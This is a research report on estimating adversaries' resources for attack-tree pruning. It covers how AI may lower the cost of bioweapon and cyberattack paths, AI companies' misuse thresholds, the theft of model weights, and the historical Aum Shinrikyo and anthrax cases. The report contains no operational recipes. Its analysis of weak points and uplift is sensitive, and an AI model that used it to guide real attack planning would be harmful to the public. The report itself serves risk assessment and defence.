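AI can bring a discarded path within reach by substituting for hired help at a lower price. Suppose a path costs $8,000 and needs a skill rating of 6, and the adversary has $30,000 and a rating of 2. If hired help costs $10,000 for each missing point of skill, the path costs $48,000 in total, which the adversary can't afford. If an AI model supplies the same help for $2,000 a point, the total falls to $16,000. An analyst who checks skill separately from money would still discard the path, because the adversary's own skill and budget haven't changed. It is safer to convert the missing skill into money at the lowest plausible price and compare the total cost with the budget. AI may be unable to supply some skills at any price, particularly those that depend on tacit knowledge,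 so each kind of skill needs its own estimate.

When many discarded paths share a step, one change to that step can also make all of those discards wrong. Suppose an adversary has $30,000, so an analyst discards 40 paths that cost $45,000 each. All 40 include the same $20,000 step. If AI reduces the cost of that step to $4,000, each path costs $29,000 and the adversary can afford any one of them.

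A low error rate is less reassuring when many cuts depend on the same step. Suppose each of the 40 cuts has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong cuts is two whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one cut is wrong, but it is extremely unlikely that most of them are. If all the cuts depend on the same step, there is a 95% chance that every cut is right and a 5% chance that all 40 are wrong. Analysts can check for this dependence by reducing the resources required for one step at a time, across the whole tree, and counting how many discarded paths return.

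Adversaries can also pool their resources. Suppose a path costs $30,000 and needs a skill rating of 6. Someone with $20,000 and a rating of 2 can't carry it out alone, and neither can someone with $12,000 and a rating of 6, but together they have $32,000 and the necessary skill. Twenty median actors from the earlier population could together afford the $100,000 path, although a plot with twenty members is much harder to keep secret. Chan and colleagues argue that organised groups can turn information from AI into operational capacity by pooling skills and infrastructure, while lone actors remain limited by their own expertise and ability to do the physical work. They think evaluators should measure uplift separately for different kinds of actor. A small group may also inherit tools that a state paid to develop, in which case its own budget is a poor guide to what it can do.

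A resource test can't assess a path that is missing from the tree. Schneier's patent suggests adding an entry for unknown attacks, but the analyst still has to estimate how many there might be. One rough method, borrowed from ecologists' estimates of animal populations, is to have two teams list paths independently and compare the lists. If one team finds 40 paths, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because analysts with similar training tend to find and overlook the same attacks.

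### Adversaries who respond to what defenders do

So far this report has treated the adversary as a set of limits, but real adversaries also watch the defender and change their plans. Risk analysts have argued at length about what this means for assessments of terrorism.

The argument grew out of a 2006 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared the risks from 28 biological agents using methods from nuclear reactor safety. DHS divided an attack into 17 stages and asked experts to estimate the probability of each outcome at each stage, including outcomes that the terrorists would choose themselves.

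The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), which DHS commissioned, found problems in DHS's assessment ranging from mathematical mistakes to how it represented terrorists. The technical chapter, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, argues that the probabilities of terrorists' decisions should be outputs of the analysis, whereas DHS used them as inputs. In the DHS model, for example, the probability that terrorists would choose an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that it was much more harmful than they had thought. Fixed probabilities are also inappropriate if terrorists can observe American defences and react to them.

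The National Academies recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who see the defences and try to achieve as much as they can. This gives a deliberately conservative estimate of the harm terrorists could cause, without requiring anyone to predict what they will actually do.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They multiply the probability of an attack by its probability of success and by its consequences, and regard the result as a useful first indicator of risk. They argue that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, whether the risk comes from a terrorist, a natural hazard or an engineered system.

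Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may use the assessment. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and choose the middle one, so the attacks the experts thought most likely would never happen. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, and then a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

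Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack of either kind would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. Without further research, the attacker would presumably choose B, and the defender should concentrate on it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he will learn it won't and try A instead. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences saves 576,000.

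Brown and Cox add that better research can reduce the threat, because an attacker who can investigate both options will give up if neither works. In their example, this reduces the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every attack then succeeds. An attacker who could do no research would choose B and succeed 60% of the time. Research therefore raises the chance of a successful attack, which is the outcome that matters to the defender, from 60% to 72%.

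Their last example applies directly to adversary profiles. A defender has records of past attacks but doesn't know that some attackers were elite and others ordinary:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

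B is nearly twice as likely as A to succeed for elite attackers, and twice as likely for ordinary ones. A seems about four times as likely to succeed in the combined figures because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who strengthens defences against A could drive elite attackers towards B, where they would be more likely to succeed.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation instead. The defender considers every set of attack probabilities consistent with what he knows, and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The soundness test similarly uses the least favourable resource values that the evidence allows.

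According to Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Ezell, a defender of the probabilistic approach, complained that his critics had "repackaged" limitations his own paper had already acknowledged. He also suggested that intelligence analysts could consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. This is somewhat persuasive, because intelligence agencies do collect information about terrorists' intentions and abilities, and it would be strange to ignore it. Brown and Cox answered that adjusting the estimates this way could be worse than useless when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't, as in the table above.

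DHS had objected to the review before its publication. Its technical response (DHS, 2008) has attachments that include a letter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about a key recommendation and a poll of experts in risk and decision analysis. DHS later promised to incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future assessments, which left it considerable room to choose which ones to adopt.

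Brown and Cox's examples show that planners who fix a single set of attack probabilities in advance can fund the wrong defences. The defenders are right that planners must weigh the possible attacks somehow when dividing money between defences, and even these examples start from probabilities of success.

Resource-based pruning is less vulnerable to this criticism than a ranking by probability. What an adversary can do with $30,000 doesn't depend on which attack he prefers or on what he has read. The cost of a path, however, often depends on what the defender does. Suppose a path costs $40,000, of which $15,000 is the cost of overcoming a security measure. The analyst discards the path because the adversary has only $30,000. The defender then drops the measure as unnecessary, and the path costs $25,000. To avoid this, the analyst should estimate costs using the defences that will remain after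 people have acted on the assessment.

### Truncation and residual risk

Nuclear engineers also discard most failure combinations, and they check that they haven't discarded too much. A reactor's fault trees can generate millions of combinations of failures that would damage the core. Engineers truncate the list by dropping combinations with an estimated frequency below some cut-off, then add up the frequencies of the rest. They repeatedly lower the cut-off and recalculate the total until it stops changing.

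Suppose that with a cut-off of one in 100 million per year, the total is 6 core-damage events per million reactor-years. Lowering the cut-off tenfold raises the total to 9, a second tenfold reduction raises it to 9.8, and a third raises it to only 9.9. The engineers can reasonably stop there, because the combinations still left out seem to add very little.

The check guards against a large number of small omissions, which can be important together. In the DHS assessment, according to the National Academies, a typical scenario for a given agent might have a probability of around 10^-10 and cause tens of thousands of deaths or more, and each agent had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios. Each scenario looks negligible alone, but 200,000 scenarios with a probability of 10^-10 and 50,000 deaths each would add up to one expected death. A cut-off of 10^-9 would remove them all, and lowering it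 would reveal the error.

An analyst can do something similar with resource-based pruning by raising the assumed budget, or the assumed reduction in required resources from AI, and recalculating the expected harm from the remaining paths. This check is worth doing, but a total that stops changing is much weaker evidence that the discarded paths are unimportant than it is for a reactor. Reactor truncation removes the least probable combinations of failures first, and these matter least because every combination ends in core damage. Resource-based pruning removes the most expensive paths first, and an expensive path may cause far more harm than a cheap one. An attacker might also seek out paths that analysts have ignored, a risk that doesn't arise with equipment failures.

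The earlier example of ten paths shows how the check can fail. Nine cheap paths had a combined expected harm of 9 units a year, and a tenth had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000,000 units. Suppose the tenth costs $400,000. Doubling the budget three times, from $30,000 to $240,000, leaves the total expected harm at 9 each time, so the total appears to have settled. A fourth doubling, to $480,000, adds the tenth path and raises the total to 109.

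The analyst has to put an upper limit on the residual risk by multiplying the harm from each discarded path by the highest credible probability that the attack happens anyway, and adding up the results. The figures have to be absolute, because relative risks can't show whether the risk left out is large or small. DHS, for example, reported the risk from each agent only as a share of an undisclosed total, and the National Academies pointed out that a threefold reduction in the harm from every agent wouldn't have changed any of DHS's results.

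To keep the residual risk from the catastrophic tenth path below a tenth of the 9 units from the others, the analyst would need to show that its probability is less than one in a million per year. Being 99% confident in the budget and cost estimates is far from enough by itself. Suppose that, in the 1% of cases where those estimates are wrong, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone attempts the attack and a 1 in 10 chance that it succeeds. The overall probability is then one in a million, which gives an expected harm of 1 unit a year, slightly above the 0.9-unit limit. This low probability depends mostly on the assumption that few people would try, and an estimate of the adversary's resources provides no evidence for that assumption.

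## Adversary budgets written into security rules and AI company policies

The soundness test needs a figure for the maximum resources an adversary could have. Regulators and AI companies have had to set such limits in writing, sometimes as numbers but more often as short descriptions. Their rules are good evidence of where an organisation chose to set the limit but much weaker evidence of what attackers can do, because the people setting it also had to consider what defence would cost and who should be responsible for it.

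### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires commercial nuclear power plants to defend against a specified attack, called the design basis threat. It is in effect a legally binding adversary profile, covering the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons, equipment and tactics they could use. The NRC wrote the first one in the late 1970s, added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, and strengthened the specification in April 2003 in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The details aren't public, but *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a US Government Accountability Office review for Congress, describes how the NRC arrived at the 2003 version.

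The NRC's threat analysts started from intelligence about what terrorists had done around the world. They excluded any capability that a foreign army was more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining capability, they considered how often terrorists had used it, whether it was on sale, and whether the attacks had taken place in stable countries or civil wars. They settled on a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but thought a bigger group would be more likely to be caught before it could act.

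This is fairly close to resource-based pruning, although it relies on what attackers have already demonstrated rather than the most they could obtain. The changes that followed are harder to defend as judgements about attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several items in the draft. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The analysts then dropped some of the weapons the industry had objected to and reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed. NRC officials told GAO that further analysis of the intelligence explained the changes. GAO didn't dispute this, but it concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence because the same staff were assessing the threat while collecting the industry's comments.

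The NRC's commissioners, who made the final decision, removed two more weapons even though the analysts had strong evidence for including them. One commissioner agreed that attackers were increasingly likely to use these weapons, but asked whether a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against them. Another thought the weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States". A 1967 rule, meant to cover a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant, exempts plants from defending against such an enemy.

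Terrorists might well be able to carry out an attack that the commissioners excluded in this way. The exclusion determines who has to deal with the attack, and it is reasonable if someone else actually does. The commissioners assigned airborne attacks, for example, mainly to the federal government. But an analyst who treated the design basis threat as a list of what terrorists can do would be pruning threats based on the defender's budget. The Department of Energy, using similar intelligence, wrote a design basis threat for its comparable sites that included weapons the NRC had left out.

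GAO also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably be expected to handle. NRC officials answered that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. That is true, but GAO's recommendation was largely meant to reduce it. The NRC did change another part of the process. According to GAO's follow-up, the threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before dealing with outside comments, which other branches evaluate first.

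The limits also applied to the NRC's exercises, in which mock attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. A plant could therefore pass without anyone learning how it would cope with a slightly stronger attack. By 2006 the NRC had approved tougher exercises, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly succeeded against the first two mock attacks.

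### Scores and tiers

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, rates attacks by difficulty. Evaluators score the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. The sum of these scores, called the attack potential, determines the attack's band. To certify a product, evaluators test whether it resists attackers up to a given band.

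Adding the scores allows one resource to make up for another, which Ingoldsby's pruning rule does not. Suppose (with invented points) that an attack scores 6 for expertise, 4 for time, 3 for equipment, and 1 each for knowledge and access. The total is 15, above a boundary at 14. If an AI model reduces the expertise score to 3, the total falls to 12 and the attack moves into an easier band. A three-point saving in time would have the same effect. But a total can hide the lack of a single essential resource, which is why Ingoldsby rejected a weighted average.

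Some AI companies' policies refer to a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for a narrower problem. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues considered how a company could stop someone from stealing a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of it. They divided attackers into five tiers of operational capacity:

1. amateurs
2. skilled individuals who take easy opportunities
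3. organised cybercrime groups, and insiders
4. institutions with leading cyber capabilities, on a routine operation
5. the most capable of those institutions, on an operation they treat as a top priority

Each tier combines people, skill, time, money and existing infrastructure. Tier 2 is roughly one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Tier 5 is roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state.

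Combining resources into tiers is convenient, but it assumes that the resources increase together. Neither a rich person with no skill nor an underpaid employee who already has access to the files fits any tier well. The assumption is even weaker in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the five levels to the theft of research ideas. A thief can learn some of these ideas from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so being in the right room may help more than having $1 million.

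The tiers also measure the ability to steal a model, which is different from the ability to misuse it. For example, a criminal gang that can break into an AI company may know nothing about biology.

### The attackers that AI companies name

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. For misuse, companies often define the threshold by how much a model could help a particular kind of attacker. The choice of attacker matters because a beginner needs far more help than an expert to carry out an attack. A threshold based only on help to beginners can leave out substantial help to experts.

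Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers existing weapons, while CB-2 covers novel ones that could be at least as harmful as COVID-19. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of such specialists. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international universities.

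CB-2 is unusually useful for pruning because Anthropic identifies scarce expertise as the bottleneck. It also sets a fixed baseline, since "otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If each model were compared only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model appearing to make much difference.

Anthropic has changed its description of the stronger attacker several times. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025. By April 2026 its example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and in May it introduced the wording about replacing a specialist. ConductAtlas, an independent tracker of company terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic regards the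 May change as a clarification. It isn't obvious whether the change made the threshold easier or harder to reach. A richer team needs less help from the model, but replacing a world-leading specialist from start to finish requires more of the model than assisting a team.

OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical, separately for each type of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if its help would let "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. It reaches Critical if its help would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

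OpenAI's cyber levels, reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), describe what the model can do but not the attacker. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model with tools is Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. At the Critical level, the attacker's own skill would hardly matter, so an adversary profile would mostly have to cover access to the model, the money to run it and the intention to cause harm.

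Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by outcome, as enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues think this describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High level, but note that a model could meet OpenAI's definition first. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off defining one in an earlier version of its policy, dropped the category in February 2026, and had not restored it by July, although it continues to evaluate its models' cyber abilities.

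*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. It is a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University and hasn't had the scrutiny of a journal article, but its quotations are easy to check. The table below uses those quotations for three companies and the July policy for Anthropic.

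| Company and version | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; a well-resourced team | No threshold | Any cyber attacker |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices; an expert; non-state actors; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers | State programmes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" | Well-resourced biological or chemical programmes |
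| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells with low or moderate skill to a well-resourced, highly skilled group | No attacker, only work that would take expert teams a month or more | A cyber attacker's budget |

Meta's policy covers the widest range in biology and chemistry, but it gives no figures for terms such as "extensive resources". For their July 2026 comparison, Anterola and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's policy that was more than a year old.

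The companies explain these choices only briefly. Anthropic writes that it focuses on the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. This is a reasonable way to avoid planning for imaginary attackers, but it relies on knowing which attackers are realistic, which the NRC's analysts found difficult even with access to intelligence reports.

Some exclusions don't depend on an attacker's resources. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and those working under pressure from a state, from the scope of its security standard at the time. Such an employee needs very little money to steal a model. Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers insiders again, up to and including the chief executive, but only in its recommendations for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic also says that parties subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to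 be treated as threats to each other's model weights. Like the NRC's rule about enemies of the United States, this exclusion depends on who the attacker is, not on how much they could spend.

### Does "low to medium resourced" discard a path?

Google DeepMind, as quoted by Zhang, argues that the actors likely to gain the most uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have low to medium resources. It considers them unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing model weights at the level of RAND's tier 3, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

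For a weakly resourced group acting alone, this is ordinary resource-based pruning. The path requires both stealing the model and using it to build a weapon, so a group that can't steal the model can't complete the path.

The argument doesn't rule out the same path for a well-resourced group, which might be able to steal the model. Google DeepMind pays less attention to such a group on the grounds that it would gain less from having the model. That may be true, but a path can be feasible even if AI adds little to it, and this one hasn't been examined.

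Which group gets the "most uplift" also depends on how uplift is measured. Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI model raises a weak group's chance of success from 1% to 10% and a strong group's from 40% to 55%. The weak group's chance grows tenfold and the strong group's by less than half, but the strong group gains more percentage points (15 versus 9). If both groups make one attempt and would cause the same harm, the AI model adds more expected harm through the strong group. This matters for attacks with many steps, because in Sandberg and Nelson's model a powerful actor is still the likely perpetrator of those.

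Even discarding the theft path for weak groups assumes that whoever steals the weights will also be the one to use them. A criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them, or a state's hackers could steal them and lose control of their copy. A group that wants the weapon could then get the model without carrying out the theft itself. To discard the path safely, an analyst would have to show that nobody capable of stealing the weights is likely to pass them on, deliberately or not.

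The phrase also contains no number, so the soundness test has no figure for the largest plausible budget. Suppose a path costs at least $400,000 and AI could reduce that at most fourfold, to $100,000. An assessor who takes "medium" to mean up to $50,000 can discard the path, while one who takes it to mean up to $1 million has to keep it, and both would be following the wording.

Google DeepMind's reasoning is a sensible guide to where to look first, since people with few resources may have the most to gain from a model. But it only supports discarding one path for one class of attacker, and doesn't justify dismissing biological misuse by well-resourced groups.

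### Undefined labels and a standard profile

Vague labels of this kind are common in the policies Zhang surveyed. Some developers use terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them, and others, including Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no attacker in either domain. One of the most precise profiles is in the 2024 policy of Magic, a small AI company, which considers a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million to spend on computing. An analyst can test a path against this profile, even if they doubt that it describes the right attacker.

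Zhang argues that the missing details affect how a company should test its models. Evaluators often let a model try the same task several times and count it as successful if any attempt works. Whether they should allow 5 attempts or 100 depends on how much time and money the attacker has. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model, and Meta says that it considers money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratory access. Unless the companies define the attacker, outsiders can't tell whether either company has succeeded. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, mostly don't publish descriptions of attackers, although they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

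Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by six attributes, with four or five tiers for each:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Uses existing interfaces | Achieves breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
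| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

The money tiers between these extremes divide at $50,000 and $1 million. Zhang chose the boundaries mainly by looking for clusters in what past attackers had spent, and calls the highest tier preliminary because there are so few cases.

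Separating the attributes avoids the main weakness of RAND's tiers. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for months with less than $1,000 but has relevant training and access to a university laboratory. Another is a criminal group of five that has up to $1 million and good technical skills, but little knowledge of its target and at most a week. The two could carry out very different attacks and would need different kinds of help from a model, even though someone might call both "moderately capable".

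The tiers still leave room for mistakes. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer products, which matches the lowest tier for technical sophistication, but assigns the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. Tiers can also be wide. The one from $50,000 to $1 million covers a twentyfold range, so an analyst applying the soundness test should use the upper end. The highest money tier has no upper end, so an analyst can never discard a path for an attacker in that tier based on cost alone.

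Anterola and colleagues would make policies comparable by estimating the harm that AI adds. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the total without AI from the total with it. Suppose 1,000 attempts a year each have a 1% chance of causing $2 million of damage, for an expected $20 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the total rises to $80 million, so AI adds $60 million. They then adjust this figure for how the company releases the model, because open weights can allow more misuse than a service the company controls.

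Unlike rules based on an attacker's budget, this approach has the advantage of still counting expensive paths with a small chance of success, which can matter if the harm would be enormous. It is also closer to recent American law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by its consequences, as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

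The calculation still depends on who the attackers are, because a skilled group will succeed more often than a beginner. In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues give every tier of attacker the same chance of completing a given stage of an attack, and they describe their inputs as illustrative. Profiles like Zhang's could help distinguish between attackers if someone could estimate how often each kind succeeds. For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the public evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold.

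## What past programmes and attacks cost

There is little public evidence on biological attacks, partly because very few groups have attempted one. Researchers have estimated what some attackers spent and achieved, but the soundness test needs the least a path could cost and the most an adversary could have. A more competent group might have succeeded for less than a failed programme spent, so that spending doesn't establish a minimum cost. A successful group may also have spent much less than it could have raised.

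### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio and became a cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. They had already tried biological weapons, in what Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme uncovered to date.

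*Chemical/Biological Terrorism* reports that the cult had about 50,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets. It had about two dozen properties in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Even so, the cult's biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed nobody.

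The chemical and biological efforts had the same leader, drew on the same fortune and worked under the same secrecy, so a lack of money can't easily explain why only the chemical one killed people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues judged the chemical effort more capable in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributed much of the difference to practical experience, which he thought mattered more in the biological work.

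Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership for holding back the cult's chemical and nuclear projects despite its wealth. Danzig and colleagues concluded that persistence was the key to its eventual success with sarin, so time is worth including in the profile as a resource. Police unintentionally delayed the cult's work considerably in 1990, when they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities, and it didn't revive the biological work until 1992.

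An analyst who tested Aum on money alone would have kept both the chemical and biological paths, which would have been right for the chemical path but too cautious for the biological one. Concluding from the biological failure that such a weapon must cost more than Aum spent would be a more dangerous mistake. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling contributed about as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept. He also thinks other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult if it had overcome the first one, so the case doesn't show which obstacle was decisive.

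The cult remained dangerous after its biological weapons programme failed. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts, and the cult turned to chemical weapons instead. An analyst who had correctly ruled out a biological attack would still have had to ask how the cult would use its money and people next.

### State programmes and tacit knowledge

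Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, offers the best-known explanation for results like Aum's. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that a programme's success depends on intangible factors such as how it organises and manages its work, and that these constrain small terrorist programmes as much as large state ones. Her 2014 book of the same title gives totals for five biological programmes:

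| Programme | Duration | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Weapons using several known agents; engineered agents still exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Only poisons for assassinations |
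| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

Iraq is the most useful comparison with Aum. Its programme employed about a hundred people and in its last five years spent at least eight times Aum's total, but its weapons were still ineffective. However, the two richest programmes were also the only two to produce usable weapons, so the table by itself is consistent with the view that money matters a great deal. (The programmes also span different decades, which makes the totals only roughly comparable.)

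Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists are stronger evidence for her view. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though specialists from another Soviet facility trained them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades. Funding apparently couldn't shorten this learning much.

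She attributes the delay mainly to tacit knowledge. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, cites an influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was published as an eight-page article. Much of what the team learned could not have fitted into the article. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure aren't enough to develop a militarily useful weapon.

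Organisation matters because no single person has all the necessary knowledge. Specialists have to work together and learn from each other, and secrecy makes that harder. Danzig and colleagues found that secrecy limited the skills Aum could draw on. Even with more money, a covert group can't simply advertise for the experts it lacks, and each new recruit might expose it.

The state programmes may make the task look harder than it would be for a terrorist, because governments wanted reliable military weapons they could store and deliver in quantity. A programme that fell short of that standard could still have been very dangerous. Eden notes that the Soviet Union, despite its inefficiency, produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria.

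### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone wasn't enough to establish where the material had come from.

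If the FBI was right, the attacker had a tiny fraction of Aum's money and achieved what Aum's biological programme could not. He had spent his career acquiring the relevant skills, and his employer supplied the laboratory. A budget test can badly underestimate what someone like this can do. Suppose a path costs $50,000, including $46,000 for equipment, and the adversary has $5,000. An analyst comparing those totals would discard the path, but if the adversary already uses the equipment at work, he needs only $4,000 and can afford it.

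The test therefore has to use the cost to a particular adversary, minus the cost of anything that adversary can already access. This doesn't mean that every insider could cause a catastrophe. The letters killed five people, and a far larger attack may need resources that no single employee has.

The letters also show how quickly one new case can change an assessment. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure as a sign of how demanding mass-casualty bioterrorism is, and wrote that only one group had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. The article appeared in its journal's July/August issue, and the first letters were mailed that September.

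### Whether technology has lowered the barriers

All of these programmes predate modern gene editing and general-purpose AI models. Eden asks whether Ouagrham-Gormley's argument still holds for CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012, when the book was nearly finished. Righetti lists teaching specialised laboratory skills as one of three ways future AI systems could lower the barriers to a biological attack.

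Some evidence suggests that models have begun to acquire this kind of knowledge. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested models on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology in 2025, the best, including some open-weight models, scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts. But the tests measured how well models answer questions about laboratory work, and a person given good advice may still carry it out badly.

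Ouagrham-Gormley anticipated part of this argument in her book. She rejects the idea that new equipment lets anyone repeat an expert's work, because machines rarely automate a whole task and their users need the skill to notice and correct errors. She argues that if all the knowledge were in the machine, every user would get equally good results, but in practice the results vary.

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction she takes from the sociologist Harry Collins. Some tacit knowledge could be put into words, but in practice people pass it on only through direct contact. The rest is too complex or too unconscious for anyone to explain. An AI model could plausibly supply much of the first kind by answering the questions a beginner would otherwise ask a colleague, but it is much less clear how it could supply the second. Her cases don't measure how much of the skill in a weapons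 programme belongs to each kind, and only trials with people doing laboratory work can show how much AI helps in practice.

AI might also weaken the organisational barrier. If one person with a model can do work that used to require several specialists, the group can be smaller and has less to conceal. Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases can't rule this out, since every programme she studied had to rely on people for expertise.

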